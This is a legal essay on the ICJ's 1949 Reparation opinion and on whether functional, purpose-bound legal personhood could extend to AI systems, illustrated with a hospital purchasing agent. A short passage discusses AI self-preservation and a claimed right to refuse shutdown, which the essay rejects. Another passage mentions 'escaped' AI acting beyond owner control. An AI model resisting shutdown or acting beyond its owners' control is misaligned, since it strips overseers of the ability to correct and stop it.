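# The ICJ's 1949 Reparation for Injuries opinion as a model for functional AI legal personhood

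## What the Court decided in 1949 and how it reasoned

In its 1949 advisory opinion *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations*, the International Court of Justice concluded that the United Nations can hold rights of its own under international law and claim compensation from a state that violates them. The Court found that the UN is a legal person, though not a state, and that its rights and duties depend on its purposes and functions. The opinion became a standard authority on the legal status of international organizations, which states usually set up by treaty. Some writers on artificial intelligence now use it, or reasoning like it, to argue that an AI system could hold a few legal rights and duties without the status of a human being.

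A legal person is anything that can hold rights or duties of its own in a legal system. Human beings are the ordinary case, but a company is also a legal person, since it can own a building, sign a lease and sue a tenant in its own name. International lawyers usually call this status "personality", and before 1949 many of them treated it as roughly the same as statehood. The UN is not a state, so its position was unclear.

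An advisory opinion is the International Court of Justice's answer to a legal question from the UN General Assembly, the Security Council or another authorized UN body. States cannot request one. The Court calls such opinions "only advisory and not binding", but they still carry weight. Gerald Fitzmaurice, a British government lawyer who had argued before the Court in this case, discussed their effect in a debate of the Assembly's legal committee, recorded in the United Nations' *Hundred and Eighty-Fourth Meeting* (1949). He said that the Assembly was free not to act on an opinion but had no competence to tell the Court that it had got the law wrong. The Polish delegate disagreed and thought that an opinion had only persuasive force.

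### The killing in Jerusalem and the Assembly's questions

On 17 September 1948 gunmen in a jeep stopped a UN convoy in the Jewish-held part of Jerusalem. One of them fired through a car window and killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the Swedish UN mediator in Palestine, and Colonel André Sérot, a French UN observer. Eban (1949), in *Letter dated 3 May 1949 from the Representative of Israel*, reported to the Security Council that a group calling itself the Fatherland Front had claimed the killing. The Israeli government suspected members of the Stern Group, an underground militia, and had arrested more than 260 of them within a week, but had not found enough evidence to prosecute anyone for the murder.

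*United Nations Security Council Resolution 57* (1948), passed the day after the killing, authorized the Secretary-General to use UN funds to pay all expenses connected with Bernadotte's death and burial. Whether the UN could recover such money from a government was a separate question. Israel, the state concerned, was four months old and not yet a UN member. Its first application for membership failed that autumn, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *UN General Assembly Resolutions*, and the Assembly admitted it only on 11 May 1949, a month after the Court gave its opinion.

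The UN General Assembly put two questions to the Court on 3 December 1948. The first was whether, when a UN agent is injured on duty and a state is responsible, the UN itself can bring an international claim against that state for the damage (a) to the UN and (b) to the victim or his heirs. The second was how, if the UN can claim for the victim, its claim fits with the rights of the victim's own state.

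Neither question named Israel or addressed whether any state was to blame. *The Jural Personality of the United Nations* (1949), an editorial comment in the *American Journal of International Law*, pointed out that a state's responsibility for an injury does not necessarily determine who can bring a claim. International law might hold a state specially responsible for harm to a UN agent and still leave the claim to the agent's own government.

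### Why the UN is a person

The Court first defined the capacity to bring an international claim as access to the usual methods by which states press grievances against one another: protest, a request for an enquiry, negotiation and, where the law allows, submission to a tribunal. States plainly have this capacity. The judges thought that whether the UN had it depended on whether the UN had international personality. They admitted that this was a scholars' term and a sometimes controversial one, and they used it narrowly in the opinion to mean that an entity can avail itself of obligations that fall on its members.

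The UN Charter, the organization's founding treaty, does not explicitly settle the point, so the judges turned to a general proposition. They wrote that the subjects of law in a legal system need not all be of one kind or be equal "in the extent of their rights", and that their nature depends on "the needs of the community". This is the Court's version of divisibility, the idea that legal personhood is a set of separate rights and duties, and that a legal system can grant some of them without the rest.

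The proposition answers the objection that the UN cannot be a legal person because it lacks the full set of rights that states have, but it does not establish that the UN is one. The judges did not treat the community's needs as enough by themselves, and they went on to examine the organization the founders had created.

The founders gave the UN organs and tasks of its own, making it more than a meeting place for governments. Members had to assist it in any action it took and carry out Security Council decisions. They also had to grant it legal capacity, privileges and immunities on their territory, and the Charter provided for agreements between the UN and its members. The judges also considered practice. Under a 1946 convention on privileges and immunities, the UN and each signatory state had rights and duties towards each other, and the judges found it difficult to see how such a treaty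 could operate unless both sides were international persons. They concluded that only "a large measure of international personality" could explain these functions and rights, and that without it the UN could not do what its founders intended.

The judges inferred the UN's personality from rights it already had under treaties that states had signed, reasoning that what the members had expressly agreed to presupposed personality. They then relied on that personality in finding a further right, the right to bring claims, which was not in those treaties. This reasoning looks somewhat circular, but the disputed right was not among the rights the judges started from.

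The Court's central finding was that the UN is an international person, which means that it can possess international rights and duties and can defend its rights by bringing claims. In the text circulated to the Assembly (United Nations, 1949), the Court added that the UN is certainly not a state, that its rights and duties are not those of a state, and that it is still less "a super-State", "whatever that expression may mean".

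The judges said that a state has all the rights and duties that international law recognizes, while those of a body like the UN "must depend upon its purposes and functions". To identify these, a court looks at what the body's founding texts state or imply, which for the UN means the Charter, and at the body's later practice. The judges then applied this rule to claims in general. The UN had 58 members at the time, according to the voting record in the UN General Assembly's *Admission of Israel to membership in the United Nations* (1949). If every claim needed the joint action of "fifty-eight or more Foreign Offices", the organization could not do its work effectively, so the judges concluded that its members must have given it the capacity to bring claims when its functions required them. This fairly modest argument from practicality supports a power to bring claims, but none of the other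 powers that come with being a state.

### Damage to the UN and damage to its agent

The judges readily accepted the first kind of claim. They reasoned that if a member state breaks an obligation to the UN and so harms the UN's own interests, property or administration, the UN must be able to claim, because otherwise it could not obtain reparation. They rejected the idea that all the other members would have to sue together on its behalf. Damages could include reasonable compensation that the UN had paid to the agent or his family, and the cost of replacing an agent killed on a distant mission.

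A claim for what the agent himself had suffered was harder, because international law already had a rule for such cases. When a state wrongs a foreigner, the foreigner's own state may take up the case. This practice, called diplomatic protection, depends on nationality, and the UN has no nationals.

The Court held that this rule did not bar the UN's claim. The rule governs claims by states, has exceptions, and rests on the principle that only the party to whom a state owes an obligation can complain of its breach. If the broken obligation was owed to the UN, that principle favours the UN. But the Court also refused to treat the UN as a quasi-state with its staff as quasi-nationals. Some governments had pointed to Article 100 of the Charter, which bars UN staff from taking instructions from any government, as a sort of substitute for nationality. The Court called this a "strained use of the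 concept of allegiance".

The Charter did not mention this power, so the International Court of Justice treated it as an implied power. The Court held that the UN has those powers which the Charter does not state but which follow "by necessary implication" because they are essential to the performance of its duties. The judges cited a 1926 opinion in which, on their reading, the Court's predecessor had applied the same principle to the International Labour Organization.

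Applying the test, the Court reasoned that the UN has to send agents into disturbed parts of the world, where they face unusual dangers. If an agent is harmed, his own government may have no legal ground for a claim, or may not want to bring one. An agent who had to rely on that government for protection might not act independently of it. Agents from weak states, or from states hostile to the mission, would be worse off than others, and a stateless agent would have no government to protect him. The Court concluded that it was essential for every agent to be able to count on the UN itself, so the Charter must imply a power of "functional protection".

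The judges limited this power to breaches of obligations that exist to help agents do their work, which excludes a state's general duties towards foreigners. When the UN uses the power, it asserts its own right to have states keep their undertakings to it and does not represent the agent. The agent's loss is part of the calculation of what the state must pay.

### The agent's own state, and states outside the UN

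The agent's government might still want to bring its own claim. The Court found no rule giving priority to either that government or the UN. It recommended "goodwill and common sense", suggested general or case-by-case agreements, and added that the defendant could not be made to pay twice for the same damage.

The Court held that the UN could bring a claim even against the agent's own state. Governments do not ordinarily bring claims for a person against a state that regards him as its own national, but the Court found this practice irrelevant because the UN's claim rests on the victim's status as its agent, not on his nationality. Fitzmaurice attached great importance to this ruling. He said in the committee debate that a UN commission might well want a member from the country where it was working, and that this person could face special risks.

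Israel was not a UN member when the Assembly asked its questions, so the Court also had to decide whether a state that had never joined could deny that the UN was a legal person in relation to it. The Court held that it could not. It reasoned that fifty states, the "vast majority" of the international community, could under international law create an entity with "objective international personality", meaning personality that holds even against states that did not join or recognize it. This is the most thinly reasoned part of the opinion. The judges gave it one sentence and cited no precedent. The argument relies heavily on the number of founding states, but the Court did not indicate how many would be too few.

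### The votes and the dissents

According to the International Court of Justice's summary of *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations*, the fifteen judges agreed unanimously that the UN could claim for damage to itself, and voted 11 to 4 that it could also claim for damage to the victim. Both answers applied to claims against member and non-member states alike. The judges voted 10 to 5 on how to reconcile the UN's claim with the rights of the victim's state.

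Judge Green Hackworth's dissent matters most for the theory of implied powers. He accepted such powers and relied on them to explain why the UN could claim for its own losses. But he argued that the UN is an organization of "delegated and enumerated powers", and that an implied power must flow from an express one and be necessary to its exercise. The majority had required that a power be necessary to the UN's duties. This is a much looser test, because the Charter states the UN's purposes very broadly and many powers would help in pursuing them.

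Hackworth also denied that the necessity was real. Agents could still turn to their own governments, and the UN could compensate a victim itself and then recover the money as its own loss. He thought the majority's concern about agents' independence showed a low opinion of the staff's fidelity. He added that the founding treaties of many other agencies contained clauses like Article 100, and asked whether each agency was to bring diplomatic claims for its employees.

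Judge Badawi Pasha objected to the majority's reliance on the 1926 precedent. He wrote that the earlier court had interpreted what the parties to one treaty intended and had laid down no general principle. Even if agents needed protection, he argued, the majority had not shown that it had to take the form of a right to claim on their account. He thought an employment contract with a compensation clause would be quicker and surer.

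Judge Krylov shared the aim of protecting agents but wanted states to agree to that protection in a convention. He thought the majority was writing law as it ought to be. He accepted that non-members could not ignore the fact that the UN existed, but held that only a special agreement could put them under a legal obligation to it. He also raised a case the majority had not addressed, in which an agent needs his own state's protection against the UN. The fourth dissenter, Judge Winiarski, generally shared Hackworth's views.

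The opinion's supporters hardly denied Krylov's charge that the Court was making law. Judge Alvarez, who voted with the majority, wrote that the Court had proclaimed "a new precept of international law", and Fitzmaurice told the committee that courts constantly make new law because they constantly meet new situations. In the same debate, Poland, Mexico and Czechoslovakia accepted the UN's right to claim for itself but rejected its right to claim for the victim. The General Assembly nevertheless followed the Court, adopting *Reparations for injuries incurred in the service of the United Nations* (1949) by 48 votes to 5 with one abstention. The resolution authorized the Secretary-General to proceed.

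### What the UN recovered

On 21 April 1950 the Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, sent Israel a claim over Bernadotte's death. In its reply, published in the United Nations' *Letter dated 14 June 1950 from the Minister for Foreign Affairs* (1950), Israel admitted serious failings in the police inquiry and enclosed $54,628 for the UN's monetary damage. It paid "without admitting the validity of all the legal contentions" in the claim. Bernadotte's widow had decided not to seek money for her own loss. Lie accepted the payment, the expression of regret and the report on the inquiry as "substantial compliance".

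Israel also paid the UN reparations for Sérot's death. JTA's *Israel Pays Reparations to U.N. in Death of French Observer* lists $25,233 to cover the $25,000 the UN had paid Sérot's widow and $233 in funeral expenses, and another $575 that the UN had claimed on behalf of his 89-year-old father.

Only the $575 clearly needed the power that had divided the Court. The rest, more than 99 per cent of the total, reimbursed the UN for its own losses, which all fifteen judges had agreed it could claim. The payment to Sérot's widow was made in much the way that Hackworth and Badawi Pasha had recommended. This supports their view that the UN could manage without the wider power, but only weakly, because the total would have been different if Bernadotte's widow had wanted compensation, and because the majority cared mainly about whether agents would feel protected before anything happened to them. The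 payments also did not test objective personality, because Israel had been a UN member for almost a year when the claim arrived.

### Being a person and having a particular right

No judge disputed that the UN was an international person. Badawi Pasha thought this was obvious, and he explained most clearly what the finding leaves undecided. He wrote that calling the UN a person defines its capacity as a subject of law, but "we shall not yet have shown that it has a particular right". In his view, no common body of law set out the rights of international persons, and each one's rights depended on the terms of its own constitution.

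The majority also separated legal personality from the right to bring a particular claim. After finding that the UN was a person, the judges treated it as "the next question" whether its rights included the right to bring this kind of claim. They went back to the Charter, asked what the UN's missions required, and argued for that one power on its own facts rather than deducing the agent's claim from personality. Whether the UN is a person is a yes-or-no question, and the Court's answer rests on the duties and capacities that states had already agreed to when they set the UN up. Which rights the UN has is a matter of extent, and each disputed right needs its own argument. Four judges accepted that the UN was a person but voted against it on the agent's claim.

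## The argument for limited, purpose-bound personhood for AI

Badawi Pasha's distinction between being a person and having a particular right is also the starting point of the argument for AI. If a legal system can recognize a person and then decide right by right what that person may do, recognizing an AI system would not commit anyone to treating it like a human being. The argument runs as follows:

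1. A legal person need not be a human being or a state.
2. Legal personhood is divisible, so a legal system can grant some rights and duties and withhold the rest.
3. The extent of a person's rights and duties can follow its function.
4. Some AI systems have functions that they serve badly without legal capacities of their own.
5. A legal system may therefore grant those systems the capacities that their functions require, and no others.

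The conclusion refers to functional personhood, meaning legal personhood limited to the rights and duties that the entity's assigned purpose requires. The 1949 opinion supports the first three premises to different degrees, but not the fourth. It also fits poorly with the words "and no others".

### What the opinion supports

The first premise was uncontroversial in domestic law long before 1949, because companies were already legal persons. The ICJ's opinion extended it to international law. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, lists more surprising legal persons, including temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the ecosystem of Ecuador. He sees little doubt that a state could give an AI system some kind of personality.

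The second premise is the Court's view that legal subjects can differ in the extent of their rights. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, who oppose AI personhood, rely on the same passage. By contrast, Justice Jaffe wrote in a 2015 New York case about captive chimpanzees that the law sorts entities in an all-or-nothing way. Chesterman accommodates both views by arguing that a legal system either recognizes an entity as a person or does not, but that the content of that status is a spectrum. He compares this to international law, where states have full personality and international organizations have varying degrees of it. For the comparison, he cites his own article on ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional organization, rather than the 1949 opinion.

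The opinion is most useful for the third premise, since the Court tied the UN's rights and duties to its purposes and functions. But the judges were interpreting what states had agreed to in an existing charter, while a legislature considering AI would be deciding what it ought to create. Supporters of AI personhood therefore have to extend the Court's rule for interpreting charters to drafting them. That seems reasonable, but the opinion is not authority for it.

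The fourth premise is about AI systems, so a 1949 opinion about the UN cannot establish it. The opinion does suggest what kind of evidence is needed. The judges pointed to specific ways the UN's work would suffer, such as the need for joint action by fifty-eight foreign ministries, and a supporter of AI personhood needs equally specific evidence.

Implied powers make the limit "and no others" hard to maintain, because an AI system with a broadly worded purpose could acquire them much as the UN did. The majority's reasoning is better suited to explaining how a functional person's powers grow than to limiting them, so a legislature that wants a firm limit would do better to follow Judge Hackworth's dissent and write a closed list of powers.

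### Two arguments from international law

Ivanova (2019), in *Legal Personality of Artificial Intelligence under International Law*, a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, builds on the opinion and calls it revolutionary for non-state actors in general. She acknowledges that some scholars read it as covering only international organizations, but replies that the Court let the range of legal subjects grow with the needs of the international community. She argues that because the Court did not define that community, it must have meant the term broadly.

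This is a weak inference, because courts leave many words undefined without meaning them to cover everything. Ivanova also takes the phrase from a textbook chapter. In the opinion itself, the judges go on to trace the new legal subjects to "the collective activities of States", which suggests that they had in mind bodies that states set up together.

Ivanova's historical argument is better. She observes that international organizations gained personality for practical reasons, and that the law formalized what was already happening. This fairly describes the UN in 1949, which already had treaties, staff and immunities. Ivanova thinks the same practical basis now exists for AI, but her examples are weak. One is Saudi Arabia's 2017 grant of citizenship to a robot, Sophia, which Chesterman dismisses as a gimmick.

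Ivanova also imagines an international organization that an AI system governs. States that had experimented with AI personality at home would give the organization very limited goals and powers, and its members would set up an insurance-like fund to cover claims for reparation. She concedes that this might create another way to escape liability, but answers that such ways already exist, and that recognizing international organizations was a first step towards rules on their responsibility. In this scheme, the organization is the legal person and the AI system manages it. The 1949 opinion would fit such a body well if states created it by treaty, but this does not show that the AI system itself could be the legal person.

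Ivanova warns that granting personality to AI at its current stage could bring "more irritation and chaos", because the systems lack real independence in their decisions. She recommends working on a framework for AI personality alongside rules on how people develop and use the technology.

Talimonchik (2021), in *Prospects for the Recognition of the International Legal Personality of Artificial Intelligence*, does not cite the *Reparation* opinion, although international personality is her subject. She treats the company as the closest analogue to AI and argues that only states can confer international personality, by treaty or by custom. She sees two ways this could happen. States could give AI systems the rights of a company in their own civil law, and this practice could gradually become international custom. Or they could reach a consensus in discussions hosted by international organizations,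 record it in a UN or UNESCO act, and then incorporate it into their own legal systems.

Neither route would give an AI system the status that the UN has. Talimonchik argues that even companies are not subjects of public international law, but only benefit from certain rules that states have made. She calls this position *indigénat* and would apply the same theory to AI. An AI system's position would then be roughly that of a company applying to the European Court of Human Rights over its property. She also confines the question to autonomous "general" AI, which in her view did not yet exist. Her article explains how states could grant AI limited personhood, but gives little reason to think that any AI system needs the legal capacities involved.

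### The responsibility gap

Most of the case for the fourth premise rests on the responsibility gap, which arises when an AI system causes harm and a court cannot fairly hold any existing legal person responsible. In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that crashes because of a decision by its learning algorithm. The manufacturer did not program that decision, the operator was not in control, and the car has no legal capacity. Mejia (2025) raises the same worry in *Persona Ex Machina*, arguing that the more independently a machine acts, the harder it is to attribute its acts to its owners and users. She explores direct liability for AI as a legal person, alongside regulation of inputs and a comprehensive insurance scheme. Brensing also summarizes 2025 work by Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who add the "escaped AI",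 which acts beyond its owner's control, and the "orphan AI", whose owner or principal has disappeared.

These cases differ from the one before the Court in 1949. The UN wanted to bring a claim, and the judges asked what it needed for its work. In a responsibility gap, someone other than the AI system has been harmed and is looking for a defendant. A self-driving car can drive well without being liable to anyone, so the gap is an argument from the community's needs and shows hardly anything about what the system's function requires. Supporters could widen the fourth premise to include the needs of people who deal with the system, but they would then have to show that a new legal person meets those needs better than the existing ones do.

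Chesterman doubts that it would. His 2020 article calls the gaps "often overstated" and warns that AI personality would shift responsibility away from the people and companies that now bear it. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, accepts that the personality of non-human entities "need not be plenary", but for limited contexts such as autonomous trading and logistics he suggests "agency status" without personhood. The system could act on behalf of humans but never in its own name, and liability would remain traceable to them. He notes that electronic agents already conclude trades, and that laws such as the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act validate those deals without recognizing machines as persons.

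Brensing answers that such arrangements work only while humans are actually in control. He quotes Chesterman's earlier remark that agency law becomes "actively unhelpful" when AI systems operate beyond the user's control or direction. The disagreement is partly about how often AI systems act so independently that naming a responsible human is a formality. But compulsory financial security, which Chesterman recommends, could compensate a victim even if nobody controlled the decision that caused the harm.

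### Companies that an AI system runs

Brensing proposes a two-company structure. An AI system runs the daily business of an operating company, which can make contracts, hold assets and provide services. A holding company owns and directs the operating company, bears ultimate liability for it, and can veto its decisions or shut it down. A natural person with fiduciary duties controls the holding company. The operating company's articles bind it to a stated purpose, forbid work on weapons, and require quarterly public reports and an annual outside audit. A violation of criminal law would trigger immediate suspension. Brensing reports that a pilot using a Cyprus company is under development.

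The reasoning is close to the Court's, but Brensing does not cite the opinion, and he mentions international organizations only in passing, as legal persons that lack consciousness. His AI system also does not become a legal person. The operating company holds the capacities, and the system directs the company's operations. He is not quite consistent about this, since he elsewhere refers to "the legal personhood of the agent itself". If the pilot works, it will show that ordinary company law can supply contracts, property and access to courts for a set purpose under human control. That would count against the fourth premise, because an AI system that can work through a company needs its own capacities less.

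Brensing's purpose clause raises a separate difficulty because it is so broad. Half of the operating company's net profits would go to research, legal initiatives and political advocacy, including advocacy for the potential recognition of artificial entities. The company would keep the other half for stability and "capability expansion". Under the 1949 majority's test, such a broad purpose could justify a long list of powers, so tying personhood to a function limits it only if the function is narrow.

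Others would fit the legal status more directly to the AI system. Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a "flexible bundle of obligations" that a legal system can adjust to the context without deciding whether the AI is conscious. Their view of personhood as divisible is close to the Court's, although they put obligations first and the General Assembly had asked the Court about a right. Claudio Novelli argues for limited personhood in civil law as a way to distribute liability among the many parties involved in an AI system. Baeyaert (2025), in *Beyond Personhood*, is more cautious and would recognize AI only in particular high-risk areas, with humans keeping ultimate responsibility. As Brensing describes these three proposals, their support comes from governance needs and civil law, not from the 1949 opinion.

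### An illustration: a purchasing agent with a fixed fund

Suppose a hospital sets up an AI agent to buy gloves, syringes and dressings for one year. The hospital sets aside a fund of €200,000, and a charter limits the agent to buying items on a list. A legislature is willing to give the agent whatever legal capacities this function justifies.

The power to contract has the strongest case, because an agent that cannot place a binding order cannot buy anything. But the order could bind the hospital instead of the agent. Chesterman notes that high-frequency trading already relies on algorithms that conclude agreements on behalf of existing legal persons. Letting the agent contract in its own name is useful mainly if the hospital wants suppliers to seek payment only from the fund. The charter would then have to limit the agent to buying listed goods with money still in the fund, and suppliers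 would need a public register where they could check the list and the balance.

An agent that contracts in its own name also has to hold the fund, since suppliers would otherwise have claims against a person with no money. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, whom Brensing quotes, similarly argue that if people can sue AI agents, the agents need assets that a court can seize. The agent's function supports owning this money, and the goods until they reach the hospital, but not buying shares or a building.

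Suppose a supplier takes a €30,000 deposit and delivers nothing. Recovering the deposit is part of running a purchasing fund, so the agent's function supports a right to sue over its own purchases. This resembles the UN's claim for damage to itself, which all fifteen judges accepted. The function does not support a claim on behalf of a nurse injured by faulty gloves, because the nurse can sue. Even for the deposit, the practical need is much weaker than the UN's was in 1949, because the hospital can sue for itself.

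Others must also be able to sue the agent, for example if it accepts €40,000 worth of syringes and does not pay. The agent's function justifies this indirectly, since few suppliers would deal with a buyer they could not sue. A legislature should make liability a condition of the power to contract.

The standard for giving an agent a legal capacity has to be that the agent cannot do its job without it. Usefulness is too loose a standard, because it could justify giving a vote in elections to an agent that buys syringes. The agent could vote for lower import duties and so buy more cheaply, but it does not need a vote to buy syringes.

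A right to refuse shutdown needs more thought, but the agent's function does not support one. The agent admittedly cannot buy anything once the hospital has switched it off, and Chesterman observes, in discussing superintelligence, that a system with some purpose would most likely serve it best by continuing to function. Brensing even counts self-preservation among the operating company's legally recognized interests, although the holding company in his model can still shut it down. But the agent has its function only because the hospital assigned it, and that function ends when the hospital ends the purchasing programme. Suppliers might fairly ask for a rule that the hospital must settle outstanding invoices before it takes back the rest of the fund. The hospital would owe that duty to the suppliers, and the agent would gain no right to keep running.

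The strict standard that excludes the vote also counts against letting the agent contract, hold the fund and sue, because it could do all its buying in the hospital's name. The agent would need its own legal capacities if the hospital wanted to cap its losses at €200,000, but the cap would help the hospital at the suppliers' expense. The agent might also need them if the hospital closed and left it trading, as in the case of the orphan AI. But the institution that gave the agent its function would then be gone, and it is hard to see why anyone should keep the agent running instead of paying the suppliers and winding up the fund.

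## Whether a functional legal person can be made to answer for harm

The suppliers in the hospital example need a court that can hear a claim against the purchasing agent, and the agent must have money left to pay them if they win. The strongest objection to AI personhood is that one or the other may be missing. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant make this objection in their 2017 article, *Of, for, and by the people*. They accept much of the argument from the 1949 opinion, which they quote to show that legal personhood is divisible, and they agree that a legislature could make a machine a legal person. They think it should not, because a legal system can create rights and duties on paper without any means of enforcing them.

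Bryson and her co-authors cite the rights of nature in Ecuador's constitution as an example of rights that work. An ecosystem cannot go to court, so the constitution lets anyone in Ecuador sue on its behalf, and in 2011 private citizens used this rule to halt a road expansion that was damaging a watershed. Duties need a similar procedure, because without one an AI system could enforce its rights against people who had no working remedy against it. Bryson and her co-authors expect people to exploit this gap by using AI systems as liability shields, and they warn that an electronic person could become a "legal black hole" for its makers' responsibilities.

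### The UN as a defendant

The UN is a precedent for functional legal personhood, but the General Assembly's 1948 questions concerned claims by the UN, and the International Court of Justice's 1949 opinion did not settle how anyone could bring a claim against it. The Court did not affirm that the UN can bear responsibility until fifty years later, in an opinion about Param Cumaraswamy, a UN special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers who faced civil suits in Malaysia over a magazine interview (International Court of Justice, 1999). The Court advised, by 14 votes to 1, that he was immune. It added that the UN might have to bear responsibility for damage its agents cause, but that national courts could not hear such claims and claimants had to use whatever means of settlement the UN provided.

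The 1999 opinion also supports the objection in a way that Bryson and her co-authors do not mention. In 1949 functional protection allowed the UN to claim compensation when a state had injured its agent. In 1999 the judges quoted the 1949 passages on functional protection to support the Secretary-General's authority to assert an agent's immunity, which helped to protect an agent from people who said that he had injured them. The judges held that national courts must give the Secretary-General's finding the greatest weight and may set it aside only for the most compelling reasons.

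### The Tin Council's creditors

The International Tin Council was an organization of 23 states and the European Economic Community that tried to stabilize the price of tin, partly by buying tin when the price was low and selling it when the price was high. Its treaty gave it legal personality, including the capacity to make contracts, own property and sue. The hospital's purchasing agent would have almost exactly the same powers. The Council ran out of money in October 1985. Mallory (1990), in *Conduct Unbecoming*, puts its liabilities to banks and metal brokers at £900 million.

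The creditors sued the member states. They argued that the Council was only a name under which the members traded, that the members had in effect guaranteed its debts, and that it had contracted as their agent. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, rejected all three arguments in *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd. v. Australia* (1989). Lord Templeman reasoned that a 1972 order had given the Council the legal capacities of a company, so the Council alone was liable on its contracts. Parliament could have made the members share the debts, but had not. Lord Griffiths agreed with regret, because he thought the creditors had suffered "a grave injustice".

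The Council's immunity had an exception for enforcing certain arbitration awards, so Bryson and her co-authors go too far when they write that nobody could sue it in an English court. Several brokers obtained awards, one of them for about £16 million, but the Council did not pay. Bryson and her co-authors also write that only diplomacy could have helped the creditors, and it did eventually help. In December 1989, as Mallory recounts, the creditors who had sued the governments accepted £182.5 million against claims of £513 million, and the states admitted no liability.

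These creditors could also have protected themselves. Mallory points out that at least five banks had left arbitration clauses out of their loan documents, and that most of the brokers kept trading with the Council after the Bank of England had warned them of possible trouble. Lord Templeman observed that anyone who deals with a corporation without guarantees or adequate security does so at their own risk. This reasoning is fair to a bank, but not to someone who never chose to deal with the corporation.

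### The Bank for International Settlements

Bryson and her co-authors use the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to show what happens when a legal system creates a person without specifying what the status includes. The founders wanted the Bank to be both a company with shares and an international person. According to an arbitral award published by the Permanent Court of Arbitration, some of them apparently doubted in 1930 that a treaty could create such an entity. They therefore had Switzerland grant the Bank a charter, and provided that the Bank's statutes would prevail over any inconsistent Swiss law.

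In 2001, the Bank compulsorily bought back all 72,648 privately held shares for 16,000 Swiss francs each (BIS 2003). Three former shareholders challenged the purchase. One of them, an investment fund, questioned whether a body with private shareholders could be an international organization, while the Bank claimed to have acted under "sovereign powers". The tribunal rejected both positions, holding that the Bank was a one-of-a-kind international organization and that being an international actor did not make it sovereign.

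The shareholders nevertheless received a further 9,052.90 francs per share from the BIS, after the tribunal upheld the buyback but found the price too low. They could bring their claim because the 1930 treaty had created a standing tribunal for disputes over the Bank's statutes. This precedent is therefore weaker than the other two. It shows that an odd legal status can complicate a case, but a claimant with a competent tribunal and a solvent defendant can still win.

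### The cholera claims against the UN

The UN's later history supports the objection much better. In October 2010, after sewage from a UN peacekeeping camp had contaminated a river in Haiti, cholera broke out and killed nearly 10,000 people. The UN had accepted two duties that should have helped the victims. *Access to Justice for Victims of Cholera in Haiti* explains that the convention on the UN's privileges and immunities obliges it to provide ways of settling private-law disputes, and that its agreement with Haiti on the peacekeeping force required a claims commission, which the UN never set up.

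In 2011 lawyers filed claims with the UN for 5,000 victims and their families. Mueller (2016) recounts in a mailing-list post, *UN accountability and "international jurisdiction"*, that the UN's legal office rejected the claims in 2013 as "not receivable", saying that considering them would involve a review of political and policy matters. In effect, the UN decided which claims against itself it had to hear.

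The victims then sued in New York. In August 2016 a federal appeals court upheld the UN's immunity, as McFadden (2016) reported in *US appeals court upholds UN immunity from Haiti cholera suit*. According to Justia's *Georges v. United Nations* (2016), the court held that the UN keeps its immunity even if it does not perform its duty to provide a means of settlement. A district court also dismissed a second class action, which the Second Circuit's *LaVenture v. United Nations* describes as substantially similar.

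In December 2016 the Secretary-General apologized, and the UN set out to raise money for Haiti. IJDH (2018), whose lawyers represented the victims, gives the target as $400 million, in two equal parts. UNDP's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026) shows that donors had given the cholera response trust fund $21.9 million by the end of 2025, about 5 per cent of that target, and nothing in 2025 itself. Some money may have reached Haiti by other routes. But donors give voluntarily, and the victims have no judgment to enforce.

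Jan Klabbers, a scholar of the law of international organizations, offers a general explanation for failures like this. In a 2015 article in the *European Journal of International Law*, he criticized functional theory, which derives an organization's powers and immunities from its tasks. He argued that because the theory is about the relationship between an organization and its member states, it can explain what the members should give the organization to do its work, but does not account for outsiders whom that work harms.

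This criticism also applies to functional personhood for AI. The hospital agent's function justified letting suppliers sue it only because the agent needed their business, and that reason does not justify letting strangers sue. If the agent wrongly lists a small manufacturer as a fraud and ruins its business, the manufacturer deserves a remedy even though the agent never needed its cooperation. A legislature would have to impose liability to strangers for their own sake, regardless of the agent's function.

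### A partial opening in Jam v. International Finance Corporation

The US Supreme Court narrowed the immunity of some international organizations in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019). The corporation, the part of the World Bank Group that finances private business, had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. Local farmers and fishermen sued the corporation in Washington, alleging that it had failed to supervise the project properly and that the plant had polluted their air, land and water.

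A 1945 statute gives international organizations the "same immunity" from suit as foreign governments. The corporation argued that the phrase meant the almost complete immunity governments had in 1945. The Supreme Court ruled 7–1 that it means the immunity governments have now, which does not cover commercial activity with a sufficient connection to the United States.

The ruling did not get the villagers any compensation. The lower courts dismissed the case again because the conduct at the centre of the claim had taken place in India, and in 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal. Removing an immunity is of limited use to victims if no court will take their case. The ruling would not have helped the Haitian victims either, because the UN's immunity comes from its own convention.

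### Conditions a legislature could attach

Supporters of AI personhood can reply that none of these failures follows from legal personality itself. States chose to give the UN immunity, and Parliament chose not to make the Tin Council's members liable, but a legislature could choose differently for AI.

The easiest condition is to grant no immunity. An AI system has none to begin with, and withholding it would remove the obstacle that stopped the Haitian claims in court. International organizations receive immunity largely to keep one state's courts from interfering with a body that belongs to many states, and that reason does not apply to the purchasing agent. After *Jam*, it would be sensible to also let victims sue where they suffer the harm.

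This would not have saved the tin brokers, who already had awards against the Council and needed it to have the money to pay them. A minimum capital requirement is meant to solve that problem, but a sum paid in at the start is not enough. As Lord Oliver recounted in the House of Lords, the first tin agreement gave the Council no power to borrow, and the second added one. The winding-up rules in the last agreement still had no provision for debts greater than the value of the tin stock. The Council borrowed heavily and traded in futures until its debts far exceeded its assets. The hospital's agent could likewise run up debts far beyond its €200,000 unless its charter limited its total debts as well as its purchases, and someone outside the hospital checked the balance.

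Compulsory insurance is better suited to protecting strangers, who cannot inspect the agent's accounts before it harms them, but it works only if victims can claim directly from the insurer. A policy that pays only after a court has held the insured liable would not have helped the Haitian victims, since no court would hear their case. Insurance also gives the insurer a financial reason to inspect the system. But policies have ceilings and exclusions, and an insurer might refuse to cover a disaster on the scale of the cholera epidemic, or charge more than the system's work is worth.

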